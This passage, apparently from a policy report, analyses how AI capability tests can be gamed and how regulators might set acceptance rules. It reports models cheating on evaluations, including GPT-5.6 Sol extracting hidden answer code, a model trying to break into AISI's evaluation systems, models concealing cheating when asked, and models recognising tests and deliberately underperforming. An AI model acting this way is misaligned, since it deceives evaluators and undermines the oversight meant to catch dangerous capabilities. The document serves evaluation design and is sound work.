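Arena is right that a gap of 17 points between identical copies is ordinary noise, but a developer that picks the highest score benefits from that noise. Margins of about 20 points either way imply a standard uncertainty of about 10, and the best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high on average. Arena's figure is lower because more votes reduce the noise.

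Arena's remedy would work well for safety tests. If a provider had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, Arena promised to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. A developer could compare 27 versions in private and choose the one with the lowest score, which may be the safest. That version would then take one official test of 100 new trials, and only the new result would count, which would bring the false-pass risk back to at most 4.7%.

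Without a new test, the risk depends on how similar the versions are. If 27 versions were all at the limit and their results were independent, at least one would pass 73% of the time. But versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that under a range of plausible correlations, 27 related versions call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. If that range also held for capability tests, the 73% would fall to between 21% and 60%.

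The correlation is hard to estimate. In one family of models, Yang and Chen measured 0.90 when they pooled all the questions but 0.46 for the average score used in the leaderboard's ranking. Outsiders also rarely know how many versions a company tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden attempts there could have been without invalidating a published result. In the running example, 13 successes justify a pass at the 5% level only if there was a single attempt. Ten successes would still justify a pass after up to 8 independent attempts, and 8 successes after up to 59.

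Selection doesn't always matter much. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of several leaderboards, estimates that selection inflated the top score on one benchmark, WildBench, by only 0.09 percentage points. Even so, the test couldn't separate the two leading models.

### Lowering the score without lowering the danger

New trials protect against lucky results, but a developer can also change the score through training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard, unlike its live votes, is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by a language model. But many dangerous-capability tests are also fixed sets of tasks, and a developer could train a model to fail those tasks without losing the underlying skill.

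*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies this kind of gaming in general. In one example, a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success in class. Once parents know the rule, they can fill an attic with unread books. The paper describes a game between two players, "Jury" and "Contestant". Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and can then change their own data, which takes money or effort. Jury wants its decisions to be right about the original data, and Contestant wants to be accepted without spending too much on the changes.

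Contestant changes the data only if acceptance is worth more than the change costs. Jury can therefore work out how much Contestant will change the data and raise the threshold to match. Hardt and colleagues prove that raising the threshold this way is the best rule when the cost equals a value for the new data minus a value for the old, as with the price of extra books. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule can take an impractical amount of computation.

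For a capability test, let $m$ be the largest reduction in the score, in percentage points, that a developer would find worthwhile to produce. The regulator has to subtract $m$ from the acceptance limit, as it would an allowance for weak elicitation. If $m$ is 5, a model passes with at most 8 successes in 100 trials instead of 13. The table shows who benefits.

| Model and developer | Rate in the test | Passes with a cutoff of 13 | Passes with a cutoff of 8 |
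|---|---|---|---|
| True rate 20%, developer games the test | 15% | 35% | 2.7% |
| True rate 10%, developer games the test | 5% | over 99% | 94% |
| True rate 10%, developer does not | 10% | 88% | 32% |

The stricter cutoff stops the dangerous model, but it does the most harm to the developer that didn't game the test, whose chance of passing drops from 88% to 32%. The easiest way for that developer to recover is to start gaming. Hardt and colleagues tested a compromise on spam data from a Brazilian social network. Rules partway between the ordinary threshold and the fully shifted one often balanced accuracy and resistance to gaming well. A cutoff of 10 or 11 successes would be a similar compromise.

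The size of $m$ also depends on what a pass is worth. Suppose lowering the score by one point costs a developer $100 million, mostly in expected penalties if someone finds out. If a pass is worth $1 billion, the developer gains by removing up to 10 points. Doubling the penalties cuts that to about 5 points, which helps every developer that leaves its scores alone. Lowering the cutoff stops working if developers can cheaply remove more than about 17 points, because a model at the limit would then score zero in more than 5% of tests, and no score would be low enough to pass.

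### The best test when developers can fake results

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, ask what test a regulator should design if it knows that applicants can secretly falsify the test's inputs. Their example is car makers that used "defeat devices", software that reduced a vehicle's emissions only during official tests. In their model, which has no sampling error, the regulator commits to a test and the applicant decides how much to falsify. Falsifying costs more the further the faked result is from the truth.

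The best test sets an official standard stricter than the real one. Applicants that meet the real standard but not the official one falsify their results to pass, while applicants that fall short of the real standard would have to falsify too much for it to be worthwhile. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification", because it helps the regulator separate the two groups.

Suppose models have true success rates between 0% and 40%, and faking a score one point lower costs the developer a tenth of what a pass is worth. The real limit is 20%, but the regulator gets every verdict right by announcing that models must score 10% or less. The developer of a model at 15% fakes a 5-point drop, which costs half of what the pass is worth, and the model passes. For a model at 21%, faking the necessary 11 points would cost more than the pass is worth, so the developer doesn't fake the score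 and the model fails.

This arrangement fails when faking uses up less of the value of a pass. At 4% per point, a developer could fake a model's score down from 20% to zero and still keep 20% of that value, so no official standard is strict enough. If safe and dangerous models are equally common, and points above and below the limit count equally, the best test guarantees a pass only at a score of zero. It passes higher scores at random, just often enough that the developer gains nothing by faking. Faking a score of 22% down to zero would use up 88% of the value of a pass, so the test passes an honestly reported 22% with a probability of 12%. Without that chance, the developer would fake the score and pass every time.

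If the penalty for danger is larger, with each point above the limit counting 100 times as much as each point below it, the best test never passes models at 22% or higher, but it passes safe models only 88% of the time.

Regulators are unlikely to announce a lottery that releases dangerous models. The scheme also depends on developers of safe models faking their scores, which would deprive everyone else of reliable information about what those models can do. The theory's results on detection are more useful in practice. If the regulator can see how much an applicant faked its result, it can discount the result accordingly, which makes faking less attractive. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detection helps most when faking is cheap. When faking costs nothing, a test without detection provides no useful information. A developer that can retrain a model for a few thousand dollars is close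 to that case, so regulators would gain more from inspecting training records than from adjusting the acceptance limit.

### Deterring developers who know their model is over the limit

Some developers may apply for a pass because they hope to be lucky. Let $c$ be the cost of applying, $V$ the value of a pass and $\alpha$ the chance that a model over the limit passes. A developer that knows its model is over the limit expects to gain $\alpha V$ and pay $c$, so applying loses money on average when

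$$\alpha < \frac{c}{V}.$$

Tetenov (2016) derives this result for drug approval in *An economic theory of statistical testing*. If a regulator commits in advance to a test with a false-pass risk of $c/V$, such applicants have nothing to gain from applying. The regulator can set the risk below $c/V$ to be sure of deterring them.

Suppose applying costs $10 million and a pass is worth $1 billion, so the false-pass risk must be no more than 1%. With 100 independent trials, that requires a cutoff of 10 successes, at which a model just over the limit passes 0.57% of the time. Under the ordinary cutoff of 13, the developer of that model would expect a profit of about $37 million from applying. Developers of safe models still have a strong incentive to apply at the stricter cutoff, since a model with a true success rate of 10% passes 58% of the time, for an expected profit of more than $570 million.

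Tetenov calculates that the risk could be as high as about 15% for an average Phase III clinical trial, the last and largest stage of testing before a drug's approval. Those trials are very expensive, which discourages companies from gambling on a bad drug. An automated AI evaluation may cost far less, while a release may be worth more.

| Cost of applying | Value of a pass | Highest false-pass risk | Passes with | Pass rate at a true rate of 10% |
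|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100 million | 10% | 14 or fewer successes | 93% |
| $10 million | $1 billion | 1% | 10 or fewer | 58% |
| $10 million | $10 billion | 0.1% | 8 or fewer | 32% |
| $100,000 | $1 billion | 0.01% | 6 or fewer | 12% |

More trials can solve the problem in the last row. With 1,000 independent trials, a rule with a false-pass risk of 0.01% allows about 150 successes, and a model with a true rate of 10% would almost always pass. The extra trials also make applying more expensive, which is a deterrent.

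Only the cost of applying counts here, because the developer has already paid to train the model whether or not it applies. If each new attempt costs another $10 million, the rule also deters retesting, since every attempt loses money on average. It doesn't deter retesting if later attempts are almost free. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, reach a similar conclusion about research with several hypotheses. They find that no correction is necessary when costs rise in proportion to the number of tests, and that a Bonferroni correction is appropriate when all the costs are fixed. If $10 million covers tests of ten versions, each test can have a false-pass risk of only 0.1%, and the cutoff falls from 10 successes to 8.

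A regulator could charge a fee instead of lowering the cutoff. Raising the total cost of applying to $47 million would make a cutoff of 13 strict enough when a pass is worth $1 billion. But the fee would also exclude a small developer with a safe model whose release is worth only $50 million, because an 88% chance of passing makes the application worth $44 million on average, which is less than it costs.

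The argument depends on three assumptions listed in Tetenov (2012), *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information*. Applicants benefit from approval even if their product is harmful, they know more about its quality than the regulator does, and they pay for the test before seeing the result. The second assumption is the weakest for AI, because developers often don't know whether a model is over the limit. With a cutoff of 10, a developer that thinks its model is equally likely to be at 10% or just above 20% would still expect a profit of about $280 million, so it would apply, and half of such models are over the limit. Tetenov's rule can't deter this developer, so the regulator has to rely on the guard band.

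The value of a pass to the developer also doesn't measure how much harm a false pass would cause. A regulator can calculate one cutoff from the loss ratio and another from $c/V$, then use the stricter one.

Economists describe the relationship between a regulator and a better-informed applicant as a principal-agent problem. In *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), the regulator (the principal) announces the test, and the applicant (the agent) then decides whether to submit a proposal. Bates and colleagues, in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), consider rewards that depend on the strength of the evidence. Deterrence still requires that an applicant with a bad product not expect to earn more than it pays.

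This leaves room for an intermediate verdict. Suppose a full release is worth $1 billion and a limited release, for example to vetted customers, is worth $100 million. The regulator allows a full release at 10 or fewer successes and a limited one at 11 to 13. The developer of a model just over the limit would then expect at most

$$0.0057 \times 1{,}000 + 0.0412 \times 100 \approx 9.8$$

million dollars, slightly less than the $10 million cost of applying. A model with a true rate of 10% would get a full release 58% of the time and a limited one another 29% of the time. The intermediate verdict helps safe models without attracting developers who know that their model is dangerous.

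*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes later work on applicants who dislike risk and on regulators who face many different applicants, both of which matter for AI. A developer that dislikes risk is easier to deter than the formula suggests, but one that will go bankrupt without a release may gamble even when it expects to lose money. A regulator that uses a single cutoff has to choose it for the developer with the most to gain. For example, a cutoff of 10 that deters a company whose release is worth $1 billion would not deter a company whose release is worth $10 billion.

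### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A developer may not need to fake results if its evaluator is willing to do it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of how to prevent this in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor that reported a violation risked losing a customer.

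The researchers ran a two-year field experiment in which some of the plants moved to a new audit system and the others kept the old one. In the new system, auditors were assigned at random instead of being chosen by the plants, and they were paid a fixed rate from a central fund. Independent staff went back to a random selection of plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

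Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although the true emissions were typically higher. Under the new system, their reports were more truthful, and they falsely reported a much smaller share of plants as compliant. The plants then reduced their pollution, probably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

A guard band would have helped little in Gujarat, because an auditor that invents a reading just below the standard can as easily invent one below a stricter standard. If an AI policy lowered its acceptance limit from 20% to 13%, an evaluator that invents results would report 12%.

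The pattern of scores can help a regulator find such evaluators, because genuine scores don't stop abruptly at the cutoff. For a model with a true rate of 10%, a score of 13 is about 1.4 times as likely as a score of 14, and at 15% it is slightly less likely. If an evaluator often reports 12 or 13 successes but hardly ever 14 or 15, the regulator should look at its records. Detecting such a gap takes many results, though, and AI companies release only a few advanced models a year. The same gap would appear if developers tested their models privately and applied only when they expected to pass.

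The experiment introduced several changes together, so it doesn't show how much central payment or repeat measurements would achieve alone. Checking a chimney is also easier than checking an AI model. A second inspector can measure the same emissions with the same kind of instrument, but two competent teams can get different results from the same model because one is better at elicitation.

### What each remedy can stop

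Regulators could combine several safeguards, each of which works against a different kind of gaming.

| Remedy | Gaming it addresses | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of tests in advance | Retesting and selective reporting | Enter many versions for official tests |
| Hidden test sets | Training on known tasks | Record the tasks when the model first sees them |
| Random rechecks | False reports and hopeful applications | Fake the result in a way that also fools the recheck |
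| Independent payment | Evaluators who want to please their customers | Change the model before the evaluator receives it |

To register a test, the developer files the model version, tasks, number of trials and cutoff before the first trial. It can still test the model privately, but this gives it no unfair advantage if the official test uses new trials. The number of official tests still needs a cap. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every result permanently and limit how many private versions a provider can test at once, for example to three. With three independent official tests, the chance that at least one model at the limit passes is 13%, so a safety regulator should either allow only one test or correct for all three. The registration should also include the scoring method, since changing it later can turn a fail into a pass. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*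 (2025) describes a public log, kept since September 2025, of changes to the leaderboard's method.

Hidden tasks prevent a developer from training a model on the exact questions, but they may not stay hidden for long. Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because information can leak and outsiders can often learn about a rule from its decisions. The leak is more direct on Chatbot Arena, where Singh and colleagues point out that companies running their own models for the leaderboard receive every prompt users send to those models. An AI developer could collect an evaluator's hidden tasks in the same way, unless the evaluator ran the model on its own computers or wrote new tasks for every test.

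New tasks don't fully solve the problem either. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena, even though its users write their own prompts. Evaluators can check for this by comparing scores on old and new tasks of equal difficulty. If a model with a true rate of 20% scored 15% on the old tasks, evaluators would need about 460 independent trials on each set for the gap to reach twice its standard uncertainty.

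Random rechecks make false passes less profitable. Let $r$ be the chance that a recheck catches a false pass before the developer has earned anything from it, and $F$ the fine. A developer that knows its model is over the limit has nothing to gain from applying if

$$\alpha\,[(1-r)V - rF] \le c.$$

With the ordinary cutoff of 13, a $10 million cost and a release worth $1 billion, the fine must be at least $570 million if rechecks catch half of all false passes, and about $2.9 billion if they catch a fifth. Small developers couldn't pay such a fine, so a regulator might have to require a deposit or insurance. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as a lever missing from research on gaming.

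A recheck can catch a false pass only if it changes whatever the developer exploited in the original test. Perez-Richet and Skreta note that US car makers do most emissions testing themselves, while the government audits the data and retests some vehicles. A car with a defeat device that recognises laboratory conditions would also pass a second laboratory test. For AI, evaluators could buy access through an ordinary customer account and test the version that the public uses. They could also inspect the original records, which would expose an invented score without a dispute over sampling error.

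Independent payment is the remedy with the best field evidence, but it might reduce the effort evaluators put into elicitation. An evaluator on a fixed fee earns the same for a day of half-hearted attempts as for a month of skilled ones, and the half-hearted attempts are more likely to end in a pass. Gujarat dealt with a similar problem by paying auditors a bonus for accuracy, which was judged by comparing their readings with the repeat measurements. An AI regulator could have a second team test some of the models and pay the first team more if the second finds nothing the first missed. However, there may be too few qualified teams to assign them at random, and teams that rely on developers for early access would still have a reason to stay on good terms with those developers.

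## What if the model itself distorts its score?

A model can also distort its score even if its developer does nothing to game the test. Evaluators call it cheating or reward hacking when a model exploits a flaw in the test, which may raise its score above its real ability. They call it sandbagging when a model recognises the test and deliberately holds back, which lowers its score below its real ability.

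Cheating and holding back require opposite corrections. Suppose evaluators think cheating adds about 5 points to scores, so they raise the cutoff in the running example from 13 successes to 18. A dangerous model that could succeed 25% of the time but holds back to 15% would then pass 84% of the time instead of 35%. If they instead lower the cutoff to 8 to correct for holding back, a safe model with a true rate of 10% that cheats to reach 15% would pass only 2.7% of the time. No single guard band can correct both errors, so evaluators have to find out which one is present.

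### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of software tasks. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

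The estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Each treatment assumes something about what Sol would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that it would have failed, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded. Dropping them assumes that the remaining runs are representative, but METR had no remaining runs for several of its most informative long tasks.

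Counting reward hacks as successes raised the estimate by a factor of about 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and at least 24 for Sol. A guard band wide enough to cover a factor of 24 would reduce a 20-hour limit to an acceptance limit of about 50 minutes, which the best models had already exceeded in early 2025.

Much less cheating can change the verdict in the running example. Suppose a model succeeds without cheating in 12 of 100 trials, cheats in 10 and fails in 78. If evaluators count the cheating runs as failures, the model has 12 successes in 100 trials and passes. If they drop those runs, it has 12 successes in 90 trials and fails, because the cutoff for 90 trials is 11. If they count those runs as successes, it has 22 in 100 trials and clearly fails.

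### Reaching a conclusion without a reliable score

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, but it still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

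This evidence has obvious weaknesses. Sol may have cheated on the other benchmarks too, and a trend can't rule out the sudden jump that an evaluation is supposed to detect. But the evidence doesn't have to be precise if a model is far from the limit, and METR had good reason to think fully automated research was still some way off.

A rule tied to the time horizon alone would have handled Sol badly. Suppose the capability limit were 20 hours. Simple acceptance would pass Sol on the 11.3-hour estimate and fail it on the 71-hour or 270-hour estimate. Guarded acceptance, which requires the top of the interval to be below the limit, would fail it under all three treatments of cheating, even though METR thought the model was not dangerous in this respect. With a limit of 50 hours, guarded acceptance would pass Sol if cheating counted as failure and fail it otherwise. The policy therefore has to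 specify in advance how to treat cheating and what other evidence may count when the main score is unreliable.

One option is to use evidence from inside a company. METR later investigated how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The public can't fully check this conclusion because the published version of the investigation leaves out some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk.

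### How common cheating is

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked in its cybersecurity tests attempted to cheat. According to the news site The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Sol cheated most in METR's tests but not in AISI's, where its rate was 12.6%. METR notes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

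AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating, and it treats the cheating rates it found as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases. When asked, the tested models didn't consistently report their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI's staff also read the records by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as they know, no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

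Undetected cheating raises the score, so it mainly risks a false fail. A false pass becomes more likely when evaluators detect cheating and count the attempt as a failure at the task, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. In a cybersecurity test, the cheating may even demonstrate the dangerous skill. AISI once set a task that was impossible because of a configuration error, and the model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service. The model failed the task, but its attempt was also evidence of what it might do to a real network.

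The cautious rule is to pass a model only if it would pass even with every cheating run counted as a success. But this rule can fail safe models. A model that cheats in 10% of runs and succeeds honestly in 5% of the others would pass about 40% of the time, whereas it would almost always pass if cheating counted as failure. It is better to fix the flaw that the model exploited and repeat all the runs on that task, since the record usually shows what the flaw was.

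### Evidence that models recognise tests and hold back

Holding back is harder to detect, because a deliberate failure can look like a lack of skill. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. The report adds that researchers have seen such behaviour mainly in laboratory settings, in simple forms they could usually detect.

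Models already commonly recognise when they are being tested. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, reported by The Decoder, the best model scored 0.83 at this, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.95 on tasks where it acted as an agent. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure both how well a model recognises tests and how recognisable a particular test is. The South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* describes research in Singapore which found that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

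A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked on being tested. If that holds for capability tests, such remarks are weak evidence that a score understates the model's capability.

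The absence of such remarks is weak evidence too. Apollo Research, a safety organisation with early access to Sol, found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. Forkast quotes Apollo's caution that the model could be less aware of the test, or that its awareness could be "less visible to evaluators". OpenAI gives a similar warning in its report on the model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

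Evaluators can still look for signs that a model is holding back. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR decide that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions added to METR's confidence. In AISI's later findings about cheating, models often took prohibited actions without mentioning them in their reasoning, so a clean review is somewhat less reassuring.

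### Why more trials do not help

The calculations for 100 or 1,000 trials assume that each trial gives new information about the model. If a single decision to hold back governs all the model's answers, the trials are not independent.

Let $s$ be the probability that a dangerous model would hold back throughout the test and score like a safe one. Let $\Lambda_0$ be the likelihood ratio for models that don't hold back. Allowing for holding back, the ratio becomes

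$$\Lambda = s + (1-s)\,\Lambda_0.$$

More trials can push $\Lambda_0$ towards zero, but $\Lambda$ can't fall below $s$.

Suppose safe models succeed in 10% of trials and dangerous ones in 25%, and a model succeeds in 10 of 100 trials. If dangerous models never hold back, this result is about 0.0007 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, which is very strong evidence of safety. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of holding back to match the safe models' success rate, that ratio is 0.101. Running 1,000 trials and getting 100 successes lowers it only to 0.100.

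With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, a pass requires a ratio of 0.01 or less. No number of trials can bring the ratio that low unless the evaluators have reason to believe that $s$ is below 1%. If only a tenth of models are dangerous, a pass is possible with $s$ as high as about 9%. A wider guard band wouldn't help, because a model that can choose its score can score low enough to pass anyway.

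Kaur generalises the argument with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If the model's true level affects its answers only through one strategy that it adopts when it recognises the test, the answers can't contain more information about the true level than the strategy does. The strategy therefore caps the total evidence from all the tests in which the model uses it. In the example above, the cap is about 3.3 bits, a factor of ten.

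Kaur acknowledges that this does not prove how tight the cap is in practice. The argument also assumes that the model follows a single strategy and carries it out well. A model that decided separately for each task, or held back clumsily, might fail easy tasks while passing hard ones, and more trials would make that pattern easier to see.

### Positive controls

Evaluators can check whether a test works at all by running it on a positive control, a reference model they know has the capability. If the reference model fails, something is probably wrong with the tasks, tools or servers. If it passes, the test can detect the capability in a model that shows it. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them, and without that rate nobody can tell how far to trust a negative result.

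The method breaks down if the tested model holds back and the reference model doesn't. In the earlier example, three failed expert campaigns lowered the odds of danger by a factor of 729. If there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would hold back in all three campaigns, the odds fall only by a factor of about 10, even though the 90% success rate measured on the reference model is still correct for that model.

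Behaviour varies so much between models that one is a poor guide to another. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. An older reference model may also be worse at recognising tests, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites evidence that this ability grows with model size. A specially trained version of the tested model would be a closer match, but the extra training that ensures it has the skill could also make it more willing to show that skill.

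### When to declare a score unusable

Evaluators sometimes have to conclude that they have no valid measurement, as METR did with Sol. Anthropic's *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model behaved as its developer intended. The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

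A policy could make this verdict less arbitrary by fixing the conditions in advance:

| Problem | The score is unusable if | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The verdict depends on how evaluators count the cheating runs | Repair the flaws and repeat the affected tasks |
| Missing data | Too few honest runs remain for any result to justify a pass | Add new tasks |
| Faulty test | The positive control fails | Repair the test and run the control again |
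| Holding back | Evaluators can't justify a low enough value of $s$ | Look for evidence outside the test, such as training records |

The last condition is the hardest to apply, because $s$ is a judgement and nobody can measure it directly. It would be a mistake to limit how often a model can mention being tested instead, even though that would be easier to check. Such a limit could rule out models whose behaviour doesn't change when they recognise a test, and it would favour models that recognise tests without mentioning it.

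The people who decide whether a score is usable should not know the score. Otherwise a developer with a high score could argue that it was unusable in order to get a second attempt, and a regulator that distrusted a low score could do the same.

### Should an unusable score count as a fail?

If an unusable score counted as a pass, a model just above the limit could raise its chance of passing from 4.7% to 100% by spoiling its own test, and developers would have little reason to prevent this. Counting an unusable score as a fail gives developers a reason to fix the problem before the test, which they are better placed to do than anyone else. AISI considers training models not to cheat a more fundamental fix than detecting cheating, but warns that such training may not be easy.

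This also fits the ISO principle that doubt counts against the party making a claim. An unusable score proves neither that the model is below the limit nor that it is above it, so a regulator could refuse a certificate but would have no basis for a fine.

Some harmless models will fail under this rule. If METR was right about Sol, an automatic fail at the Critical level would have been wrong and could have halted development under OpenAI's 2025 framework. The same mistake would be much less serious at the High level, where the safeguards already exist. The rule is also unfair when the evaluators caused the problem, as with AISI's impossible task. In that case, they should fix the test and repeat it, up to a set number of times, while the model stays under its existing restrictions.

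A more serious objection is that developers might remove the signs of a problem without fixing it. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising models for evading oversight can teach them to evade the monitoring instead. METR praised OpenAI for not training Sol against its written reasoning, which would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. It also saw Sol's open misbehaviour as a sign that OpenAI could detect worse misbehaviour. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If a policy fails models for visible cheating, evaluators therefore also need access to training records to check whether the developer trained the model to stop cheating or only to hide it.
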